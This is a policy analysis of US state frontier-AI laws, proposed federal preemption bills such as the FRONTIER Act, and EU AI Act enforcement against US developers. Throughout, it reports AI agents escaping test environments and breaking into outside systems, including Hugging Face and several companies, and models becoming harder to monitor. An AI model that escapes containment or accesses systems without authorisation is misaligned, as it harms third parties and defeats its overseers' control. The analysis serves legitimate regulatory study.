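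These efforts did not deter state legislatures as a whole. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit group, told the Associated Press that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans had introduced some of them. Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed limits on chatbots, and the Illinois frontier bill won almost unanimous support. On 1 December the technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year, with interest from both parties.

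By then the administration also had other priorities. In March it had sent Congress a framework for overriding state laws by statute, and in November the Justice Department formed another AI task force to police misuse. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the new group would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and serve as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

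### The constitutional case against SB 53

The Colorado and Minnesota cases concern how AI systems treat people, not catastrophic risk. The equal-protection argument does not apply to SB 53, which draws no distinctions by race or sex. The memorandum that created the task force lists other grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

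Existing regulations are the weakest of these, because no federal agency has binding safety rules for frontier developers that could conflict with SB 53. The frontier safety accord that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and a company can follow both it and SB 53.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that trade. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated farms in Iowa and North Carolina. The producers argued that a state law with such effects outside its borders is almost always invalid. The Supreme Court rejected that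 rule and upheld California's law by five votes to four. The Court was mainly concerned with whether a state discriminates against outsiders to protect its own businesses.

SB 53 does well on this test because it treats a Texas developer the same as a San Francisco one, and most of the companies that bear its costs are Californian. Trump's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders is much less persuasive after *Ross*.

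The pork decision left challengers two openings. First, six of the nine justices still accepted that a court may strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. SB 53's burden is mostly paperwork for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is small beside the harms it addresses, though a challenger would add the costs of the New York and Illinois versions. Second, California's pork rule applied to meat sold in California, while SB 53 covers even models that a developer has not sold. A developer with no staff, computers or customers in the state would have a strong argument that California cannot regulate it. Few of today's leading laboratories fit that description, but more could if companies moved to escape the law. The "speed limits" bill proposed in December 2026 is more vulnerable,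 because it would restrict the research itself and not just require documents about it.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient when a state makes a business publish purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, but much stricter when the business has to express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled against the state in two such cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held the same about making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

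Parts of SB 53 are safe under these rulings. Incident reports describe events and go to a state agency in confidence, and a model's release date and intended uses are facts about a product. The summary of catastrophic risks may be more vulnerable because it contains a company's own judgement of how dangerous its model is, which looks similar to the reports on harm to children.

California could reply that the 2024 cases involved laws that pressed companies to pass judgement on lawful speech, such as posts and videos, whereas SB 53 deals with weapons, hacking and loss of control. It could add that developers choose what their frameworks contain, and that the state has long required risk warnings on ordinary products. I expect these arguments would be enough to uphold most of the law.

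The risk summaries are the part most likely to be eliminated. Without them, the public would have the developers' general promises but no account of how well a particular model met them.

Trump told the Commerce Department to look for disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment, so his advisers had First Amendment challenges in mind. Such a challenge is the most serious constitutional threat to California's SB 53.

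#### Foreign affairs

Trump's order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and a challenger could argue that state safety laws intrude on the president's conduct of foreign policy. The best precedent for this argument is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The president had meanwhile agreed with Germany and other countries to rely on voluntary settlement. The Supreme Court struck down the law, 5–4, because it interfered with that policy.

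The insurance case depended on formal agreements with foreign governments. SB 53 deals with present dangers to public safety, a traditional concern of the states, and does not single out any country. A general wish to beat China is a much weaker basis for overriding state law than the agreements with Germany. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also refused to let a president override state law with a memorandum, even one meant to carry out an international court's judgment. The argument for overriding state AI laws on foreign policy grounds would be stronger if the United States promised other governments that its AI developers would face only voluntary rules.

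#### Who might sue

The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although a company can sometimes challenge a law earlier. The likeliest plaintiff is xAI, which builds frontier models. It has already sued Colorado and Minnesota over AI laws, and in late December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing AI training data. Other developers have less to gain. Several published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and a company that sued to avoid describing its safety practices could look as if it had something to hide. The Justice Department could sue on its own, but it would lose the advantage it had in Colorado, where a company with an obvious stake in the case had already sued.

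## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress could displace state AI laws outright, which Executive Order 14365 could not do. Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several ways to do this since May 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026. The 2025 proposals would have overridden state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place, while the summer 2026 proposals would have written much of the state laws' content into federal law.

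### Three kinds of preemption, floors and ceilings

Express preemption occurs when a clause in a federal statute forbids states to regulate a subject. Since 1967, for example, federal law has barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California. When a state law is challenged, courts must decide how far the clause reaches, and the outcome can depend on a single word.

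Under conflict preemption, federal law can override a state law without an express clause if the two clash or the state law obstructs a federal aim. The states' federal equivalence clauses are meant to prevent such conflicts. For example, if a federal law required developers to keep the theft of a model secret during a police investigation, and a state law required them to disclose it publicly within three days, no company could do both, and the state requirement would be preempted.

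Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, even for rules that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal immigrant registration rules. A detailed federal system for frontier models might displace state laws in the same way, which is why most bills list the state laws they preserve.

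A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. If Congress made developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state could still require reports within 24 hours if the rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A ceiling also makes safety depend on federal officials, and a hedge is supposed to protect against those officials changing policy.

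### Two failures in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation to their tax and spending bill, which passed the House by 215 votes to 214. They used a budget reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on new broadband money. A state could then have kept its AI laws by refusing the money.

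Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with more exemptions. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a law like SB 53, because no state had a frontier AI law at the time and much of the opposition concerned children, fraud and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. But the attempt's failure left the states free to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state frontier bills that month, all of which omitted some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as developer liability.

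House Republican leaders next tried to override state AI laws through the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year, often with unrelated measures attached. Trump called for a single federal standard in November. Members of both parties objected, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill would not include one. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later.

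### The White House framework of March 2026

In its recommendations to Congress, the White House distinguished between developing AI and using it. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wants Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep general laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, zoning rules for AI infrastructure, and control over their own governments' use of AI. It said states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

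The long list of exemptions would not protect the frontier laws. SB 53 applies from the start of training, so it comes about as close to regulating development as a state law can. Frontier AI's interstate nature explains why Congress may regulate it, but does not by itself prevent states from doing so. California may regulate many interstate businesses until Congress acts.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The release came within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote for a frontier AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*,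 2026).

In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents to CAISI and hire federally licensed auditors. These "independent verification organizations" would also have judged whether a framework was good enough, which Illinois does not require of auditors.

The draft's standard was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which could be lenient toward developers. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million. A successful product could easily bring more benefit than that, so an auditor might approve it.

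The draft would have overridden more state law than it replaced. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. But the draft would also have overridden AB 2013, California's training-data law, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Smaller developers would have had no federal duty to describe their training data, and the federal watermarking standards would have been voluntary.

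Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported criticism from the House Democrats' commission on AI. According to Axios, the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

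### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the draft's sections on jobs, education and research.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws aimed at AI model development | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
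| Duration of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | Large developers | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
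| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |

Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No state law in force lets officials halt a model this way. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on that ground only through these orders, so a president could not use export controls for the same purpose.

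The narrower override gained the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation still criticised the preemption clause and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's ban on punishing whistleblowers would probably survive, because it falls outside the three subjects that the bill bars states from regulating.

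The override is narrower but permanent, and its wording is unclear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, reads this as covering only new state laws, which would leave SB 53 in force. But "new" could also mean additional to the federal duties, and "enforce" suggests that the sponsors had existing laws in mind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, so companies would have a good argument that it overrides all three. Congress could settle the question by adding a cutoff date for the laws covered.

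Commerce could raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Commerce would need a new act of Congress to cover them, and the states could no longer do so with their own reporting rules.

### What each text would do to California's incident reports

Suppose that on 1 March a developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers. The developer finds out on 5 March, and nobody is hurt. Under California's reading of SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, the developer does not have to report the incident to the state. If the escape had injured someone, the developer would have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 20 March.

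| Text | California's reporting duty | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | Unenforceable until 2035 | None |
| White House framework | At risk as a rule on AI development | Depends on the bill Congress writes |
| June draft | Unenforceable for three years | Report to CAISI within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Unenforceable, as its sponsors explain it | Report to Commerce within 72 hours |
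| Federal floor | Remains | Federal minimum applies as well |

Both 2026 House texts would cover the escape, because they count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it causes harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill (the FRONTIER Act), concludes that any model's escape from its test environment would qualify. The developer would have to report by 20 March under the June draft and by 8 March under the FRONTIER Act. Each further day of delay could cost $1 million, whereas California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

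The FRONTIER Act would improve on California's rule on paper, but it looks much worse after a policy reversal. Its preemption clause would take effect immediately, while Commerce would have 180 days to open the reporting channel, so developers might have nowhere to report for up to six months. A hostile administration could prolong that gap by missing the deadline.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write. If Commerce wrote none, a company could argue that no state had properly joined. The bill would also put a state's lawsuit on hold whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violations. A weak federal case could therefore block a strong state one, and a settlement that bound the parties could end the state's case. Trahan's office had promised that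 under the June draft the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", but the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials block state enforcement.

Under the June draft, at least, California would not have had to repeal SB 53 and could normally have enforced it again after three years.

### The Senate talks and the November elections

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a stronger bill that would have overridden state AI laws, placed a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, including harm that no specific rule mentions.

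The senators were now considering limits on dangerous releases, an idea that California and New York had both abandoned. A duty of care alone would not require companies to report anything. Unless the senators added a reporting rule, California would lose its incident reports, and only federal officials could use the new power to block models.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The Democratic victory also removes the easiest route to an override without safeguards, because Republicans will no longer be able to attempt one through reconciliation using only their own votes.

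A Democratic majority does not guarantee that the state laws are safe. Trahan is a Democrat, and two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats also cannot easily pass a strict federal law, because they would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. The most likely result of divided government is that no federal law passes and the state laws stay in force.

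Two House proposals of 19 November, after the election, would keep stronger state laws in force, unlike the summer's bills. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies with the current Congress, so the November proposals matter mainly as an opening position for the next one.

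### How Congress ended California's vehicle rules

Congress did end a major California rule in 2025. Federal law lets the state set stricter vehicle emission standards than the national ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Under Biden, the EPA approved waivers for three sets of rules, including one to phase out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

Republicans used the Congressional Review Act against the waivers. The Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation by simple majority in both chambers. Senate Republicans went ahead even though the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised that the waivers were not regulations of this kind, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had agreed. The resolution on the car rule passed the House with the support of 35 Democrats and the Senate by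 51 votes to 44. Trump signed all three resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The dozen or so states that had adopted California's car rule also lost it.

Congress cannot use this method against SB 53. California needed a federal waiver to regulate car emissions, and Congress revoked it, but the state needs no waiver to regulate AI developers. An override would take an ordinary statute, which would need 60 votes in the Senate, or a reconciliation bill that complied with the limits on what such bills can contain. The politics also differ. Carmakers and fuel companies had fought the emission rules for years, and drivers could see how the rules would affect their next car, whereas few voters will notice whether OpenAI has to publish a safety framework.

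The episode still shows two risks. First, a Senate majority ignored its own adviser's reading of the rules when it cared enough, and it could also abolish the 60-vote threshold. Second, a state power that rests on a federal regulation can disappear quickly. If the FRONTIER Act became law, California would exchange a law that stands on its own for a power that depends on Commerce regulations, much as its emission standards depend on federal waivers. The next Congress might cancel newly issued Commerce regulations on state enforcement in the same way, and the Congressional Review Act would then bar Commerce from issuing substantially the same rules again.

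### The case for one national rule

Sponsors' first argument for the federal bills is the cost of complying with differing state laws. Peters described the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The burden is small while a company can satisfy all three state laws with one framework, but it will grow if New York's regulator writes new rules, Illinois adds its audits and California limits self-improving AI. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits, continuous assessments and daily penalties would probably cost the largest developers more than the state laws do now. Companies would mainly gain a single regulator and protection from future state laws.

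Competition with China is a weaker argument against the laws in force. A duty to publish a framework or report an escape does not slow a training run. If such duties endangered the American lead, a federal version would endanger it too. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". The argument does have force against a state cap on companies' computing power for research, because a cap could slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones.

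Another objection is that a few states govern everyone. The laws of California, New York and Illinois shape what developers publish nationwide, although Texans had no vote on them. So far the laws have mostly given Texans more information and have not taken any product away from them. The objection would be much more serious if California delayed models that Texans wanted to use.

The most direct objection to hedging is that it undoes an elected government's choice. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it after he won. Supporters of that decision can fairly complain that state officials brought back some of what voters had rejected. But the voters of California, New York and Illinois elected their legislators too, and a president's victory does not give him their powers. Congress was also elected in 2024, and the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking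 state AI laws. The objection would be stronger if Congress had passed an override and states had tried to evade it.

Obernolte and Trahan make a better argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that a framework should be durable enough to survive changes of administration. A federal statute would be harder to reverse than Biden's order. It would also apply to a developer that left California, and could give officials powers that no state has. These are good reasons for a federal law, but Congress could set national duties and still let states enforce stricter ones, with some duplication.

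### State laws as a template and a bargaining chip

State laws have already shaped the federal bills. The FRONTIER Act takes its 10^26 threshold, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its description of a deceptive model from SB 53, with small changes. Its registration system, including the three named contacts, and its 72-hour deadline resemble New York's. Its audit rules closely follow Illinois's. It also uses the phrase "designation and empowerment" of senior staff, which appears in both the Illinois text and the first New York bill.

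In a blueprint of 2 June 2026, OpenAI also proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A company that must already meet such duties in California loses little if they become national, and it gains if other states can no longer add to them.

It is harder to show that the state laws gave their supporters bargaining power, though the timing fits. In 2025, before any frontier law was in force, the proposed overrides came with no safety duties. In June 2026, with SB 53 in force, New York's law signed and the Illinois bill through the legislature, the offer included audits. By September it included a power to block models. But models also became more dangerous over the same months, and the Hugging Face attack made the risk easy to see. The state laws probably explain the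 reporting and audit provisions, which copy them, but they explain much less about the power to block models, which none of them contains.

Any bargaining power the states have depends on keeping their laws. A permanent override would take it away immediately, while the value of the federal duties would depend on how later administrations enforced them. With an expiry date, as in the June draft, Congress would have to renew the bargain or let the states resume enforcement.

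## How the EU AI Act reaches US developers

Congress could override every state law on frontier models, but it cannot repeal an EU law. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a little over six months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. These were the first binding safety duties on US frontier developers after the revocation, and they began five months before California's SB 53 took effect. For the first year, however, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not punish developers that ignored them.

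### Selling in Europe brings a developer under the Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, meaning it makes the model available there for the first time, wherever it is based. A San Francisco company does this when it sells chatbot subscriptions to Germans or lets a French firm build software on its model. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU's amending law of July 2026 kept this rule. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

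The duties increase with the computation used to train a model. CSIS puts the lower threshold at 10^23 operations, above which developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that the harm could spread through products built on it. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

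The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users and access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). California would need a new law to cover a small but dangerous model. The EU's main duties do not depend on revenue, so a laboratory that spends heavily and earns little must follow them if it releases a large model in Europe.

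### What the Act requires for the largest models

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose AI model crossing the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This is the closest surviving equivalent of the notices that Biden's order required, although the EU does not require a list of large computing clusters.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds four continuing duties. Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and they must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

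The Act's duty to mitigate is stronger than anything in the state laws. California lets a developer publish a weak safety framework as long as the developer describes it truthfully and follows it, while the Commission can decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. However, the Act's wording is very broad and leaves the practical detail to a separate Code of Practice.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the AI Office will start supervising those models then, according to dpa's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three came out before the cut-off. The effect of this delay is limited because developers replace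 their leading models quickly, and few people will still depend on a model from early 2025 in August 2027.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

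Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has also promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests, with more detailed questions. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically violate the Act, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance.

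Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Christoph still listed Meta as the most prominent non-signatory in May 2026. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. For catastrophic risk, Meta's refusal is a larger gap than xAI's partial signing. The Act still binds Meta, but the Commission has to judge its safety practices without an agreed checklist.

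Signatories commit to reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", CSIS reports.

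Illinois will require auditors to check whether a developer followed its own documents. The Code's evaluators test the model itself, which is a better check on safety. But the company first decides whether an exception applies, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that its new model is similar enough to its last one to qualify.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

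The EU's rules on access to models are unusually strong. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during testing. The developer may have to give evaluators at least the access its own employees have, and to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must take into account any contract between the expert and the developer in at least the previous twelve months.

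The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act to order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the EU market. California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power under their frontier laws.

Article 101 of the Act sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives 1 percent for these refusals. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $600 million. California, whose maximum is $1 million per violation, would have to prove 600 violations to reach that amount.

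Two features make the system useful as a hedge. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so a developer cannot pick a lenient national regulator, as companies could under the GDPR. The Commission also has five years after a breach to impose a fine, so a breach in December 2026 would remain punishable until December 2031, almost three years after Trump's term ends.

### What the AI Office has done so far

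The AI Office spent the first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and these remain its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Their weakness became clear when the EU sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

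On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies worldwide and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The safety questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and how models are monitored after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

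The harder cases came from models that escaped during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

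OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

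Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. After four months with its new powers, the Commission had therefore not fined OpenAI or Anthropic or ordered either to change anything. That is not especially slow, since under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. However, California's attorney general went to court first, using much older laws.

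The reporting duty has worked less well. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until August. A first unreported incident after that would be a much clearer test of its resolve.

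In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Whether the office has enough people

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. In May, CSIS counted about eighteen models above 10^25 operations, which would leave roughly two specialists per model. Each developer employs far more people than that to build and test a model.

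A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists advises the office. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. The office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying the safety of AI systems. Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

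The office is short of people for its task but much better staffed than New York's new AI office.

### Unreleased models, secret filings and military use

Because the Act depends on a sale in Europe, a developer that offers a model only to American customers owes Brussels nothing for it.

It is disputed whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act (2024) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release from its definition of general-purpose models. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, adds that the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product for others. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive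 questions".

The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development, and a duty to notify during training would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release.

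The two positions are compatible if a model's eventual release in Europe brings its earlier development under the Act. On that reading, the Commission has a strong case for regulating a model that a company tests and then sells to Europeans, and a weak case for regulating one that is never released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included experimental models, so the case for regulating them is closer to the weak one. The Commission could instead argue that the escape exposed poor risk management at a company that sells powerful models in Europe. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg. An EU court might take years to settle the question.

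The Hugging Face attack therefore exposed a different gap in each law. California's law covers unreleased models, but state officials said it did not require a report of the attack because nobody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even when nobody is hurt, but the AI Act may not cover the model responsible.

Confidentiality also limits the Act. The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information that developers submit, so the public cannot read their risk assessments or incident reports.

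The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that built a special version of its model for the Pentagon would not have to account for that version to EU regulators. SB 53 has a similar gap for the federal government's lawful activity. Neither law would hedge against the federal government itself using frontier AI dangerously.

### What Americans gain from duties owed to Brussels

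Of the Act's duties, the security duty probably benefits Americans most. It requires developers to protect both the model and its infrastructure, and US developers keep most of their models' weights in the United States. Someone who stole the weights could misuse them against people anywhere, so better security at a US data centre protects Americans as much as Europeans.

Testing done to comply with the Act can also help US users if the developer fixes a flaw by retraining the model rather than only adding a filter for European users. The Commission's strongest power is to order a model withdrawn from the EU market, but the company could keep selling it in the United States. Such an order would still warn American customers and state attorneys general of a problem with the model.

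The AI Act gives American officials little direct information. Biden's order required developers to report test results to the US government, but under the AI Act they report to the EU's AI Office. An administration that had abandoned domestic reporting would not automatically see those reports, and neither would California.

The AI Office runs a secure online tool that lets employees report violations to Brussels. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the tool is open to people who work with developers of general-purpose models. An American engineer who used it would run a risk, because SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover disclosures to a foreign regulator.

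Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so the Commission would have less reason to act on a danger that mainly threatened Americans. Most catastrophic risks from frontier models cross borders, so this is a modest weakness for threats such as engineered diseases, but it is a larger one for a model that was unusually good at attacking American voting systems, for example.

### European and state coverage compared

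CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law.

| Subject | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations |
| Known models above it, May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
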